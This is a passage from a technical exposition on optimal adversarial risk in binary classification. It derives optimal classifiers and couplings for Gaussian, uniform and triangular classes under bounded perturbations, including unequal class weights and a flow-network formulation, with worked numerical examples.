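It remains to choose w so that this risk equals the bound from the coupling. Bhagoji and colleagues do this with Lagrangian duality, but a geometric argument also works. The optimal z is the closest vector to μ, in the length ‖·‖_Σ, among all those the adversary may add. These vectors form a convex set, so moving from z toward any other allowed z′ cannot reduce the distance to μ, which means (z′ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹y ≤ 0. If we choose w = Σ⁻¹y, this inequality becomes wᵀz′ ≤ wᵀz, so no allowed vector changes the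 score more than z does. The adversary's best attack on this classifier is therefore the same shift that the coupling uses. The numerator becomes wᵀ(μ − z) = wᵀy = α*², the denominator is α*, and the risk is Q(α*).

If the adversary can cancel μ completely, then y = 0, α* = 0 and the optimal risk is ½.

The best linear classifier is therefore optimal among all classifiers here, which is not always true, as the earlier example with class 0 on both sides of class 1 showed. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) also proves that linear classifiers are optimal against a Euclidean adversary, by projecting the problem onto a line, but it assumes an extra condition on μ when the covariance is general. With unequal class weights, the optimal boundary shifts to a parallel hyperplane, as *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff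 in Classification* (2021) shows for an adversary that may change each coordinate by up to ε.

In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) restate the theorem by describing the optimal classifier against the adversary as the ordinary Bayes classifier for the shifted classes N(±y, Σ). They also prove the lower bound without couplings. The adversary can shift a whole class by a fixed vector, so a classifier's adversarial risk on the original data is at least its ordinary error on the shifted data, which is at least Q(‖y‖_Σ) for every classifier.

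This argument also shows that an adversary who knows only each input's label and the two distributions can force every classifier to have a risk of at least Q(α*). It does this by adding the same vector to every input of a class.

### An example with two features

Let the class means be ±μ with μ = (2, 0.5), let Σ be the identity matrix, and let the adversary change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.5. This is called an ℓ∞ adversary because the ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change in any coordinate. Because Σ is the identity, the convex problem separates into one problem per coordinate. The adversary cancels a coordinate of μ if its size is at most ε, and otherwise shrinks it by ε. So z = (0.5, 0.5) and y = μ − z = (1.5, 0).

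The optimal classifier has weights (1.5, 0), so it ignores the second feature. Its adversarial risk is Q(1.5), about 0.067. The Bayes classifier uses both features, with weights (2, 0.5). The adversary can change this classifier's score by up to 0.5 · (2 + 0.5) = 1.25, so its adversarial risk is Q((4.25 − 1.25)/√4.25) = Q(1.455), about 0.073.

A less suitable shift gives a weaker bound. If the adversary pushes each class straight toward the other's mean, z is proportional to μ, and the largest shift within the budget is z = (0.5, 0.125). This leaves y = (1.5, 0.375) and a lower bound of Q(1.546), about 0.061. The bound is weaker because the shift uses only a quarter of the change allowed in the second coordinate. The Bayes classifier gives an upper bound of 0.073, so the optimal risk lies between 0.061 and 0.073.

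The Bayes classifier loses more ground as the budget grows:

| Budget ε | Weights of the optimal classifier | Its adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of the Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0.5) | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0) | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.159 | 0.198 |
| 1.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.309 | 0.404 |

The Bayes classifier's risk reaches ½ at ε = 1.7, but the optimal risk stays below ½ until ε = 2. For ε between these values, a constant classifier has lower risk than the Bayes classifier, and a classifier that uses only the first feature has lower risk than both.

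With many features, two problems with the same Bayes error can have very different optimal adversarial risks, as an example from Dan and colleagues shows. Take d features with identity covariance and an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d. In one problem every coordinate of μ equals 6/√d, and in the other the first coordinate is 6 and the rest are 0. In both problems μ has Euclidean length 6, so the Bayes classifier has error Q(6), about one in a billion. In the first problem the adversary can cancel every coordinate, so the optimal adversarial risk is ½. In the second it is Q(6 − 6/√d), which is only about 1.4 in a billion for 10,000 features.

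### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In the two-feature example, the optimal classifier for ε = 0.5 pays for its robustness when there is no adversary. Its ordinary error is Q(2), about 0.023, while that of the Bayes classifier is Q(√4.25), about 0.020. Classifiers between the two have weights (1, t) with t between 0 and 0.25, and their errors are

ordinary error = Q( (2 + 0.5t)/√(1 + t²) )  and  adversarial risk = Q( 1.5/√(1 + t²) )

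As t grows, the ordinary error falls from 0.023 to 0.020 and the adversarial risk rises from 0.067 to 0.073. The adversary can exactly cancel the second feature's contribution to the average score, so under attack this feature adds only noise. No classifier of any form minimizes both the ordinary error and the adversarial risk, because the Bayes classifier is the only one with the lowest ordinary error, apart from changes on sets of probability zero.

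The conflict arises because the adversary's norm doesn't match the shape of the data. Bhagoji and colleagues show that it disappears when the adversary's norm is ‖·‖_Σ, because moving a point by one standard deviation then uses the same budget in every direction. The best shift is along μ, with z = εμ/‖μ‖_Σ, so the remainder y points in the same direction as μ, and α* = ‖μ‖_Σ − ε. The Bayes classifier is therefore optimal at every budget up to ‖μ‖_Σ, where the optimal risk reaches ½.

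For a Euclidean adversary the optimal weights have an explicit form, which Kumano (2026) uses in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, a study of models that learn a classification rule from examples in their input:

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ

Here I is the identity matrix, and τ is the number for which the cancelled part z = τw has length ε. It is zero when ε = 0 and grows with ε. If the features are uncorrelated, feature i gets weight μ_i/(σ_i² + τ). Without an adversary, a feature with a small variance can get a very large weight even if its mean is small. A positive τ limits this, because a large weight also lets the adversary change the score by a large amount.

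For example, suppose the means are ±(1.5, 0.5), the two features are uncorrelated with standard deviations 1 and 0.25, and the Euclidean budget is 0.5. Without an adversary, the second feature is more informative, because its mean is 2 standard deviations from zero while the first feature's is only 1.5. Solving for τ gives τ = 0.25, with z = (0.3, 0.4) and y = (1.2, 0.1).

| Classifier | Weights | Error without an adversary | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.5 |
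|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | (1.5, 8) | 0.006 | 0.192 |
| Optimal for ε = 0.5 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.020 | 0.103 |

The optimal classifier uses both features this time but relies far less on the second. It has about half the Bayes classifier's adversarial risk but more than three times its ordinary error.

Kumano's analysis also shows that a Euclidean adversary causes no conflict exactly when μ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying μ by Σ can change its length but not its direction. The norms therefore need not match everywhere. Low-dimensional hidden structure in the data can also reduce the conflict. According to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Javanmard and Mehrabi showed in 2024 that one classifier can come close to both optima when the data have such structure.

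### Learning the classifier from a sample

So far the classifier could depend on the true μ and Σ. Bhagoji and colleagues also ask how well a learner can do with n labelled examples when Σ = I and μ is drawn from a Gaussian centred at zero. After seeing the examples, the learner's best prediction for the next input is again a pair of Gaussian classes, with means ±μ̂, where μ̂ is the average of μ given the data. The theorem applies to this pair, so the lowest expected risk of any learning method is the average of Q(α*) over possible samples, with μ̂ in place of μ. (The predicted classes actually have slightly more variance than the original ones, because μ̂ is uncertain, and the published formula omits this.) This sharpens an earlier result. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single example can be enough for an ordinary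 error of 1% in cases where robustness to an ℓ∞ adversary requires many more. Up to constants, it placed the number needed between ε²√d/log d and ε²√d. Its lower bound counts only the cases in which the adversary can make the two predicted classes identical. Bhagoji and colleagues also count the cases in which the classes still differ but overlap, so they get the exact lowest risk for every n instead of two bounds with a gap between them.

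Both results average over a random μ. Dan and colleagues consider the worst case over all μ and Σ with the same α*, and find that the unavoidable excess over the optimal risk shrinks in proportion to d/n, with a factor of roughly exp(−α*²/2). A simple method nearly achieves this rate. It estimates μ and Σ from the sample, solves the convex problem with these estimates, and uses the resulting weights. The classifier that Schmidt and colleagues analysed uses the estimated mean directly as its weights, without solving the convex problem. With more data it converges to the Bayes classifier, so in the two-feature example at ε = 0.5 its risk would approach 0.073 rather than the optimal 0.067.

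## One-dimensional classes with different spreads

When two Gaussian classes have equal variances, shifting all of one class towards the other gives an optimal coupling. This fails when the variances differ, because the densities cross twice. Suppose class 0 follows N(0, 1), class 1 follows N(0, 4), the classes are equally common, and ε = 0.25. The densities cross at −1.36 and 1.36. The Bayes classifier assigns label 0 between these points, where class 0 is denser, and label 1 outside them. Its error without an adversary is 0.339.

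Near the right-hand boundary, class-0 inputs must be paired with class-1 inputs to their right, where class 1 has excess mass. Near the left-hand boundary, the pairing must go to the left, so a single translation cannot work for both. If we shift class 0 to the right by 2ε = 0.5 and pair the mass where the shifted density overlaps that of class 1, the matched mass is 0.330. Smaller shifts give more overlap, and a shift of zero gives the most, because both densities are symmetric about 0 and fall off on either side. But with no shift, the coupling pairs only inputs at the same position, so the matched mass is 0.339, which is just the Bayes error without an adversary.

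### When pairing in order works

The monotone map pairs the two classes in order from the left, so the lowest tenth of one class goes with the lowest tenth of the other. This pairing is optimal for strictly convex costs but can be useless under the threshold cost, as the six-point example showed. Pydi and Jog give an example with Gaussian classes, N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), and ε = 0.1. The monotone map moves every input by 1, which is more than 2ε = 0.2, so its transport cost is 1 and its lower bound on risk is 0. The overlap coupling from the previous section has a transport cost of 0.311 and gives a lower bound of Q(0.4), about 0.345.

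With N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), the monotone map sends x to 2x. At ε = 0.25, it moves an input by at most 2ε only if |x| ≤ 0.5, which holds for 38% of class 0. The resulting bound is 0.191, well below the Bayes error.

If any coupling can give every input a partner within 2ε, the monotone map does too. Let F0(x) and F1(x) be the shares of each class at or below x, so their inverses give the quantiles. Pydi and Jog prove that D_ε = 0 exactly when F0⁻¹(t) and F1⁻¹(t) differ by at most 2ε for every t between 0 and 1, which means that the monotone map never moves mass farther than 2ε. To see why no other coupling can do better, suppose that at some t the class-1 quantile lies more than 2ε to the right of the class-0 quantile. The class-0 inputs up to their quantile make up a share t of their class, but less than a share t of class 1 lies within 2ε of them. Any coupling must therefore pair some of these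 class-0 inputs with class-1 inputs more than 2ε away.

A similar fact holds for finite samples. In *A fast algorithm for maximal propensity score matching*, Ruzankin (2017) proves that if two groups have the same size and every member must have a partner, pairing members in order of score minimises the largest distance within any pair.

The solution is therefore to cut the line into pieces and use the monotone map only on pieces where it can pair all the mass. Pydi and Jog cut the two classes at different places and allow paired pieces to have unequal mass. When the masses differ, only as much mass as the smaller piece holds gets close partners.

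### The five-region coupling

Let the classifier give label 0 between −b and b, and label 1 outside. A class-0 input is vulnerable if |x| is at least b − ε, and a class-1 input is vulnerable if |x| is less than b + ε. The first-order condition fixes b:

p0(b − ε) = p1(b + ε)

In the example, b = 1.82, so class-0 inputs are vulnerable from 1.57 outwards and class-1 inputs up to 2.07. The coupling also needs two inner cuts, at −r and r. We choose r so that class 0 has as much mass between r and b − ε as class 1 has between r and b + ε. Here r is about 0.50. The cuts divide each class into a middle, two flanks and two tails:

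| Region | Class 0 | Class 1 | Distance within pairs | Mass of class 0 | Mass of class 1 | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | −0.50 to 0.50 | −0.50 to 0.50 | 0 | 0.380 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| Right flank | 0.50 to 1.57 | 0.50 to 2.07 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| Right tail | beyond 1.57 | beyond 2.07 | 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.151 | 0.059 |

The left flank and tail are mirror images of the right ones.

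The transport plan pairs each class-0 input in the right tail with a class-1 input exactly 2ε farther out. The first-order condition makes the shifted class-0 density equal to the class-1 density where the tail begins. Beyond that point, the class-1 density falls more slowly, so every position has enough class-1 mass to receive the shifted class-0 mass, with some left over.

On the flanks, the two pieces have the same mass, so the monotone map pairs all of it. The map moves mass a distance that grows from 0 at r to 2ε at the outer end. For instance, a class-0 input at 1 is paired with a class-1 input at 1.34.

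Two comparisons of cumulative mass, measured from r outwards, show that the map never moves mass inwards or farther than 2ε. Class 0 is denser than class 1 up to the crossing at 1.36 and less dense after it, so its cumulative mass is larger until the two totals meet at the end. The map therefore moves mass only outwards. If class 0 is shifted outwards by 2ε, it has no mass before r + 2ε and is denser than class 1 from there to b + ε. Its cumulative mass is then smaller than class 1's until the two totals meet at the end, so no partner lies more than 2ε away.

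In the middle, class 0 is denser throughout, so every class-1 input there is matched with a class-0 input at the same position, and some of class 0 is left over.

The five regions pair 0.816 of each class, so the matched mass is 0.408. The remaining 0.184 of class 0 is in the middle, at least 1.57 away from the remaining 0.184 of class 1, which is in the tails. The pairing includes all the vulnerable inputs of class 1, and it matches all the vulnerable inputs of class 0 with safe inputs of class 1. The unpaired part of class 1 is therefore its safe mass minus the vulnerable mass of class 0, or 0.3015 − 0.1172 = 0.1843. This difference, p1(A^−ε) − p0(A^ε), is the classifier's advantage over a constant classifier. The coupling's cost equals this advantage, so the classifier's risk equals the matched mass of 0.408, and no classifier has a lower risk.

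### Where the boundary goes

The pieces of the transport plan fit together only if b satisfies the first-order condition. If b were smaller, the density of class 0 at the start of its tail would exceed that of class 1, and some vulnerable class-0 inputs would have no partner 2ε farther out. If b were larger, the monotone map on the flank would move some mass farther than 2ε just before the outer end.

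At the Bayes boundary, 1.36, the condition fails by a wide margin. The density of class 0 at 1.11 is 0.216, while that of class 1 at 1.61 is 0.144. Moving the boundary outwards therefore protects more class-0 mass than it exposes class-1 mass, and this remains true until b = 1.82, where both densities are 0.117. The effect on the two classifiers is as follows:

| Boundary | Error without an adversary | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.25 |
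|---|---|---|
| ±1.36 (Bayes) | 0.339 | 0.423 |
| ±1.82 (optimal for ε = 0.25) | 0.353 | 0.408 |

Taking logarithms turns the first-order condition into a quadratic equation. Frank gives its solution, which for equally common classes with standard deviations σ0 < σ1 is

b = [ ε(u + v) + √(4ε²uv + 2(u − v) ln(σ1/σ0)) ] / (u − v), where u = 1/σ0² and v = 1/σ1²

Frank also proves that this classifier is the only optimal one at every budget, apart from the labels of the boundary points. The boundary has moved by 0.46, almost twice the budget. In her other worked examples, the optimal boundary stays within ε of a Bayes boundary.

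A constant classifier is never optimal here, unlike in the equal-variance case. The quantiles of N(0, 4) are twice those of N(0, 1), so the distance between the two quantiles at level t grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. By the quantile condition above, D_ε is positive for every ε, and the optimal risk stays below ½. But the advantage over a constant classifier soon becomes very small as ε grows. At ε = 1, the boundary is at ±3.57 and the optimal risk is 0.494.

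### Unequal means

If the means also differ, the two boundaries are no longer mirror images. Let a and b be the left and right ends of the interval that gets label 0, with class 0 still the narrower class. Each end has its own first-order condition:

p0(a + ε) = p1(a − ε) and p0(b − ε) = p1(b + ε)

Pydi and Jog show that the resulting classifier is optimal, again using a coupling with five regions, but now with a separate inner cut on each side. The argument for the tails and the middle is unchanged. On the flanks, the shifted density of class 0 may no longer stay above that of class 1 all the way to the outer end. Two Gaussian densities with different variances cross at most twice, and the first-order condition places one crossing at the outer end, so at most one other can lie inside the flank. The same inequality between the running totals therefore still holds.

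For example, if the mean of class 1 moves to 1, the classes follow N(0, 1) and N(1, 4). At ε = 0.25, the interval with label 0 grows from (−1.85, 1.18) to (−2.44, 1.48), and its left end moves about twice as far as its right end. The optimal risk is 0.367, compared with 0.378 for the Bayes classifier.

### Uniform and triangular classes

Suppose one class is uniform on an interval I and the other is uniform on an interval J that is at least as long. Pydi and Jog prove that the best region for the class on I is I^ε, the interval extended by ε at each end. The adversary then cannot cause any error on that class. It can cause an error on every input of the other class that lies in I^2ε. If ν is the distribution on J, the transport cost is D_ε = 1 − ν(I^2ε), and the duality theorem gives

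R*_ε = ½ · ν(I^2ε)

Pydi and Jog's theorem omits the factor ½, as does their 2021 journal version. For example, let I run from −1 to 1 and J from −3 to 3, with ε = 0.5. Then I^2ε runs from −2 to 2 and contains 2/3 of the class on J. Without the factor, the theorem gives an optimal risk of 2/3, which is impossible because a constant classifier has risk ½. The correct value is 1/3.

The coupling for this example has a middle and two flanks but no tails. Between −0.5 and 0.5, each input of the class on J is paired with an input of the other class at the same position. On the right, the monotone map stretches the other class's mass from [0.5, 1] to [0.5, 2], moving it by at most 1, which is 2ε. The left side mirrors this. Pydi and Jog's figure shows a coupling of this kind. The formulas in their appendix describe a different map for nested intervals, which can move mass farther than 2ε when J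 is much longer than I.

A symmetric triangular density rises linearly from zero to a peak and falls linearly back to zero. For two such classes of different widths, Pydi and Jog find three cases, provided that 2ε is smaller than both the full width of the narrower class and the difference between the half-widths:

- If the wider class extends more than 2ε past the narrower one on both sides, the best region for the narrower class is an interval.
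- If it does not, but the classes come within 2ε of each other, a single threshold is optimal.
- If the classes are at least 2ε apart, a threshold between them has zero risk.

When both classes peak at 0 and have half-widths 1 and 3, raising ε from 0 to 0.25 moves the interval's ends from ±0.75 to ±1.06. The optimal risk at ε = 0.25 is 0.359. First-order conditions again determine the ends, and the coupling has the same five regions as for Gaussian classes.

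### Whether there is a general recipe

All these couplings depend on the densities crossing only a few times, both in their original positions and after a shift of 2ε. On the flanks, for example, the argument works only if each difference between running totals rises once and then falls back to zero. If a class has several peaks, the difference can change direction many times, and the monotone map on a flank may then move mass too far. Pydi and Jog ask whether there is a general coupling strategy like the one for total variation distance, which pairs mass in place wherever two densities overlap.

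For finite samples on the line, Ruzankin's algorithm is such a strategy. It takes a maximum allowed distance, which he calls a caliper, and sweeps through both sorted groups from the left. If the first remaining points of the two groups are within the caliper of each other, it pairs them. Otherwise it discards the one farther to the left, which can no longer be paired. Ruzankin proves that this produces the largest possible number of pairs. With a caliper of 2ε, the result is an optimal coupling for two classes with equally many points. In the six-point example, with class 0 at 0, 1 and 2.5, class 1 at 1.5, 3 and 6, and a caliper of 1, the sweep discards 0 and then finds the two pairs of the optimal coupling, 1 with 1.5 and 2.5 with 3.

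An exchange argument shows that pairing the first compatible points never reduces the total number of pairs. Let x and y be the first remaining members of the two groups, and suppose they are within 2ε of each other. If a largest matching pairs x with y′ and y with x′, then x′ lies to the right of x, and y′ lies to the right of y. The distance between x′ and y′ is at most the longer of the distances in the two old pairs, so we can pair x with y and x′ with y′ without losing a pair. If the matching uses only one of x and y, we can replace the pair containing it with (x, y).

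The sweep also gives bounds for densities. Each input is first rounded to a grid with spacing h, which moves it by at most h/2. The sweep then runs over the grid with a caliper of 2ε − h, pairing at each step as much mass as both positions still hold. Every pair was within 2ε before rounding, so the matched mass is a lower bound on adversarial risk. If both classes have densities, the bound approaches the optimal risk as the grid becomes finer. The optimal risk in one dimension can therefore be approximated numerically even when the densities cross many times.

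No explicit formula seems to be known yet for the optimal coupling of two arbitrary densities. Pydi and Jog (2022) prove that an optimal coupling exists, but they obtain it as a limit, which gives no direct way to write it down. *Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen's Theorem for Eventual Domination* (2025) considers a broader family of costs that take only the values 0 and 1. It lists two open questions about them: how to recognise an optimal coupling from the pairs it contains, and when an optimal coupling can send each point to a single destination.

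## Classes of unequal frequency

The duality theorem as stated assumes that each class makes up half of the data. Suppose instead that class 0 follows N(−1, 1) and makes up 80% of the data, while class 1 follows N(1, 1) and makes up 20%. Most of class 0 then has no partner in class 1, so no coupling can pair the two classes fully.

One could ignore the class weights and couple p0 with p1, since each has total probability 1. This still gives a valid bound. Every pair within 2ε contains a vulnerable input with weight at least 0.2, so the risk is at least 0.2 times the share of such pairs. At ε = 0.5, the best coupling puts 61.7% of pairs within 2ε, which gives a bound of 0.123, below the optimal risk of 0.186. The bound falls short because each 1% of class 1 (0.2% of the data) is paired with 1% of class 0 (0.8% of the data), so three quarters of the class-0 mass in these pairs does not count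 toward the bound.

### Pairing only part of the data

A partial coupling avoids this waste. It pairs mass only within distance 2ε, takes no more from class 0 at any place than w0·p0 supplies and no more from class 1 than w1·p1 supplies, and leaves the rest unpaired. By the midpoint argument, every pair contains a vulnerable input. The vulnerable inputs of class 0 supply at most w0·p0(A^ε) of the paired mass and those of class 1 at most w1·p1((A^c)^ε), so

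matched mass ≤ w0·p0(A^ε) + w1·p1((A^c)^ε) = R_ε(A)

This holds for any weights and any classifier. By the duality theorem for unequal classes, the best partial coupling attains equality, so the optimal adversarial risk is the greatest weighted mass of the two classes that one can pair within 2ε. Two papers prove this theorem in forms that look quite different.

### Swapping the labels

García Trillos and Murray use ordinary optimal transport by constructing two distributions of equal mass. One is the labelled data distribution ν, whose points are pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. The other, ν^S, is ν with every label swapped. The transport cost between a point of ν and a point of ν^S is 0 if they have the same label and lie within 2ε of each other, and 1 otherwise.

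Because the copy's labels are swapped, two points with the same label come from opposite classes:

| | Copy, label 0 (class 1, mass w1) | Copy, label 1 (class 0, mass w0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Original, label 0 (class 0, mass w0)** | 0 if within 2ε, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| **Original, label 1 (class 1, mass w1)** | 1 | 0 if within 2ε, otherwise 1 |

Without the penalty for different labels, every input could pair with its own copy at distance zero, and the total transport cost would always be 0.

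Let C_ε be the lowest cost of coupling ν with ν^S. The theorem is

R*_ε = ½ (1 − C_ε)

The table shows why this is the greatest matched mass, M. The free pairs in the top left cell form a partial coupling of the two classes, as do those in the bottom right cell, so the greatest total mass of free pairs each cell can hold is M. The remaining 1 − 2M costs 1 per unit however we pair it, so C_ε = 1 − 2M and the formula gives M.

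García Trillos and Murray's own proof goes through sets:

1. Kantorovich duality turns the cheapest coupling into a search for the best prices, which we can again take to lie between 0 and 1. Two such prices never differ by more than 1, so pairs with different labels impose no constraint, and the problem splits into one problem for each label.
2. Slicing the prices into layers, as in the equal-weight proof, leaves one set for each label:

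   C_ε = sup over A of [w0·p0(A) − w1·p1(A^2ε)] + sup over B of [w1·p1(B) − w0·p0(B^2ε)]

3. The midpoint step replaces each set and its 2ε-expansion by an erosion and an expansion of ε, so that the second supremum becomes that of w1·p1(B^−ε) − w0·p0(B^ε).
4. Replacing A by its complement turns the first supremum into the second plus w0 − w1. If S is the second supremum, then C_ε = 2S + w0 − w1.
5. The optimal risk is w1 − S, which equals ½(1 − C_ε).

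When the two classes have equal weights, C_ε reduces to D_ε and the theorem reduces to the earlier one. García Trillos and Murray need the general form to certify decision boundaries that move as the adversary's budget grows.

### Transport between unequal masses

Pydi and Jog (2022) leave the two classes as they are and change what counts as a coupling. Let class 1 be the rarer class. All of its mass must go somewhere, but class 0 only has to supply enough mass to receive it. Under the threshold cost, the cheapest such plan costs

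sup over B of [w1·p1(B) − w0·p0(B^2ε)]

This result is their generalisation of Strassen's theorem, and they also prove that some plan attains the minimum. A plan's cost is the mass of class 1 that it does not match to mass of the other class within 2ε. Subtracting the minimum cost from w1 gives the greatest mass that can be matched, so the two papers' results agree.

Pydi and Jog write the optimal risk as

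R*_ε = w1 · [1 − min over q of D_ε(q, p1)]

where q ranges over the probability distributions with w1·q ≤ w0·p0 everywhere. In other words, we choose from class 0 a portion with as much mass as class 1, the portion that is hardest to tell apart from class 1, and apply the equal-weight theorem to these two. If the classes are equally common, the only portion available is the whole of class 0.

The formula also gives the condition under which no classifier can beat one that always answers with the more common class. This constant classifier has risk w1, and it is optimal exactly when every set B satisfies w1·p1(B) ≤ w0·p0(B^2ε), which means that every group of rare-class inputs has at least as much common-class mass within 2ε. In Frank's example with densities (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, where class 0 is the rarer one, the constant classifier became optimal at ε ≈ 0.225. The critical group at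 that budget is class 0 above 0.633. It makes up 0.111 of the data, and class 1 has exactly the same mass within 2ε of it. At a slightly smaller budget, the group has more mass than class 1 has within 2ε of it, so a threshold does better.

García Trillos and Murray describe their theorem as valid for arbitrary metrics, and Pydi and Jog state theirs for a very general class of metric spaces. Both claims are too broad, because the step from 2ε to ε requires midpoints, as it did for equal weights. In the earlier whole-number example, both formulas give an optimal risk equal to the share of the rarer class, but the true optimal risk is 0.

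### Finite data as a flow network

For finitely many points, the theorem is about flows through a network. A source connects to each class-0 point by an edge whose capacity is that point's mass. Each class-0 point connects to every class-1 point within 2ε of it by an edge of unlimited capacity, and each class-1 point connects to a sink by an edge whose capacity is its own mass. A flow through this network is a partial coupling, and the value of the largest flow is the greatest mass that can be matched.

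A cut is a set of pipes whose removal stops all flow. The smallest-capacity cut avoids the unlimited pipes in the middle, so for every close pair it must include the pipe at one end or the other. The points whose pipes are cut form a vertex cover, and as in the equal-weight case, every vertex cover yields a classifier that is vulnerable only at points in the cover. The capacity of the smallest cut therefore equals the optimal risk. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, which Ford and Fulkerson published in 1956, the largest flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. In Pydi and Jog's proof for finite sets, which uses linear programming, the optimal dual variables are all 0 or 1 and mark the points whose pipes are cut. Pydi and Jog extend the result to other distributions by approximating them with finite ones and taking a limit of the couplings.

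To see the effect of weights, take the six points from before, with ε = 0.5, and give class 0 a total mass of 0.7 and class 1 a total of 0.3. The largest flow is as follows:

| | Class 1 at 1.5 (0.15) | Class 1 at 3 (0.10) | Class 1 at 6 (0.05) | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Class 0 at 0 (0.20)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| **Class 0 at 1 (0.10)** | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Class 0 at 2.5 (0.40)** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
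| **Unmatched** | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | |

The matched mass is 0.25. The threshold at 4 is vulnerable only at 1.5 and 3, whose masses also sum to 0.25, so it is optimal. The thresholds at 0.75 and 2, which tied with it when all points had equal mass, now have risks of 0.50 and 0.55. The class-0 point at 2.5 must split its mass between two partners, which was never necessary with equal masses.

Koperberg (2022), in *Couplings and Matchings*, shows that for finite sets, Strassen's theorem and Hall's marriage theorem each follow easily from the other. He gets from matchings to couplings by replacing each point with a number of copies proportional to its mass, which turns the weighted problem into an ordinary matching problem. He also remarks that any maximum-flow algorithm will find the coupling.

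Datasets with unequal class counts need no special treatment in this form, because every sample carries the same mass. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) bounds the accuracy of any model this way, using the largest matching between samples, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues drew equally many samples from each class in their 2019 computations.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows that labelling some inputs at random never lowers the optimal risk with two classes, whatever the weights. It can with three, as in the earlier case of three mutually close points from different classes. If the points are equally common and the adversary can bring any two of them together but not all three, a classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels at each meeting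 place has an error of ½, compared with at least 2/3 for a deterministic one.

### Gaussian classes with weights 0.8 and 0.2

In the example from the start of this section, a classifier that gives label 1 above b satisfies the first-order condition if 0.8·p0(b − ε) = 0.2·p1(b + ε). Taking logarithms gives

b = ln(4) / (2(1 − ε))

Unlike with equal weights, the best threshold moves further into the rarer class as the budget grows. At ε = 0.5, the Bayes threshold b = 0.69 is too low. The weighted density of class 0 at b − ε is exactly twice that of class 1 at b + ε, so a small move to the right protects twice as much mass as it exposes. The two densities are equal only at b = 1.39, which is the best threshold for this budget.

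| Budget ε | Optimal threshold | Its adversarial risk | Its error without an adversary | Adversarial risk of the Bayes threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.155 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.186 | 0.137 | 0.208 |
| 0.75 | 2.77 | 0.1998 | 0.192 | 0.272 |

To certify the threshold at ε = 0.5, we slide class 1 left by 2ε = 1 and pair mass wherever the weighted densities overlap. The weighted density of class 1 becomes 0.2 times that of N(0, 1) and crosses the weighted density of class 0 at b − ε = 0.886. Class 1 has the lower curve to the left of the crossing, with mass 0.2·(1 − Q(0.886)) = 0.1625, and class 0 has the lower curve to the right, with mass 0.8·Q(1.886) = 0.0237. The matched mass is the sum, 0.186. The two terms are also the masses of the vulnerable inputs in class 1 and class 0, so the matched mass equals the risk of the threshold.

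The other two forms of the theorem give the same number. In one, the unmatched part of class 1 has mass 0.0138, all of it above 1.886, and 0.2 − 0.0138 = 0.186. In the other, the label-swap coupling has transport cost 1 − 2·0.1862 = 0.628, and (1 − 0.628)/2 = 0.186.

Most of this risk falls on the rarer class, class 1. The optimal classifier for ε = 0.5 is vulnerable on 81% of class 1 but only 3% of class 0. With no adversary, the Bayes classifier misclassifies 38% of class 1 and 4.5% of class 0.

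As ε approaches 1, the threshold goes to infinity, the risk approaches 0.2, and the classifier approaches one that always answers 0. At ε = 1, the shift moves class 1 exactly onto class 0. Its weighted density is then a quarter of class 0's at every point, so all of class 1 can be matched and the matched mass is 0.2. Below that budget, a threshold always does slightly better than the constant classifier, because far enough to the right the shifted class 1 still outweighs class 0. Above ε = 1, the first-order condition no longer gives the best threshold. At ε = 1.5, its solution is −1.39, which is the worst threshold, with a risk of 0.814. With equal weights, either constant classifier was optimal from ε = 1 onwards, but here only "always 0" is.

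Frank argues that for Gaussian classes like these the solution of the first-order condition lies within ε of the Bayes boundary, but the proposition she relies on covers only small budgets. In this example, the boundary moves by less than ε only when ε is below 1 − ln 2, about 0.307. At ε = 0.5, it moves by 0.69.

The shifted coupling works equally well in many dimensions. For classes N(±μ, Σ) and any of the adversaries allowed in the equal-weight theorem, the best shift z and the remainder y = μ − z are the same as before. With α = ‖y‖_Σ and L = ln(w0/w1), the optimal risk for α > 0 is

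R*_ε = w0·Q(α + L/(2α)) + w1·Q(α − L/(2α))

and the optimal classifier gives label 1 when yᵀΣ⁻¹x exceeds L/2. Only the position of the boundary depends on the weights, not its direction. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, use the same shift for unequal weights with a different loss, although their formula for the classifier leaves out the term that depends on L.

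### A proof without couplings

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, by Dobriban, Hassani, Hong and Robey, gives the same result for a Euclidean adversary and classes that spread equally in all directions. By their theorem, the optimal classifier is the Bayes classifier for the same weights, with each mean moved a distance ε towards the other. One of their figures uses the numbers above: means at distance 1 from the origin, a minority share of 0.2 and ε = 0.5. Dobriban et al. also describe the effect as an amplified imbalance. The threshold of 1.39 is what a Bayes classifier would use for the original classes if class 0 were 16 times as common as class 1 rather than 4 times.

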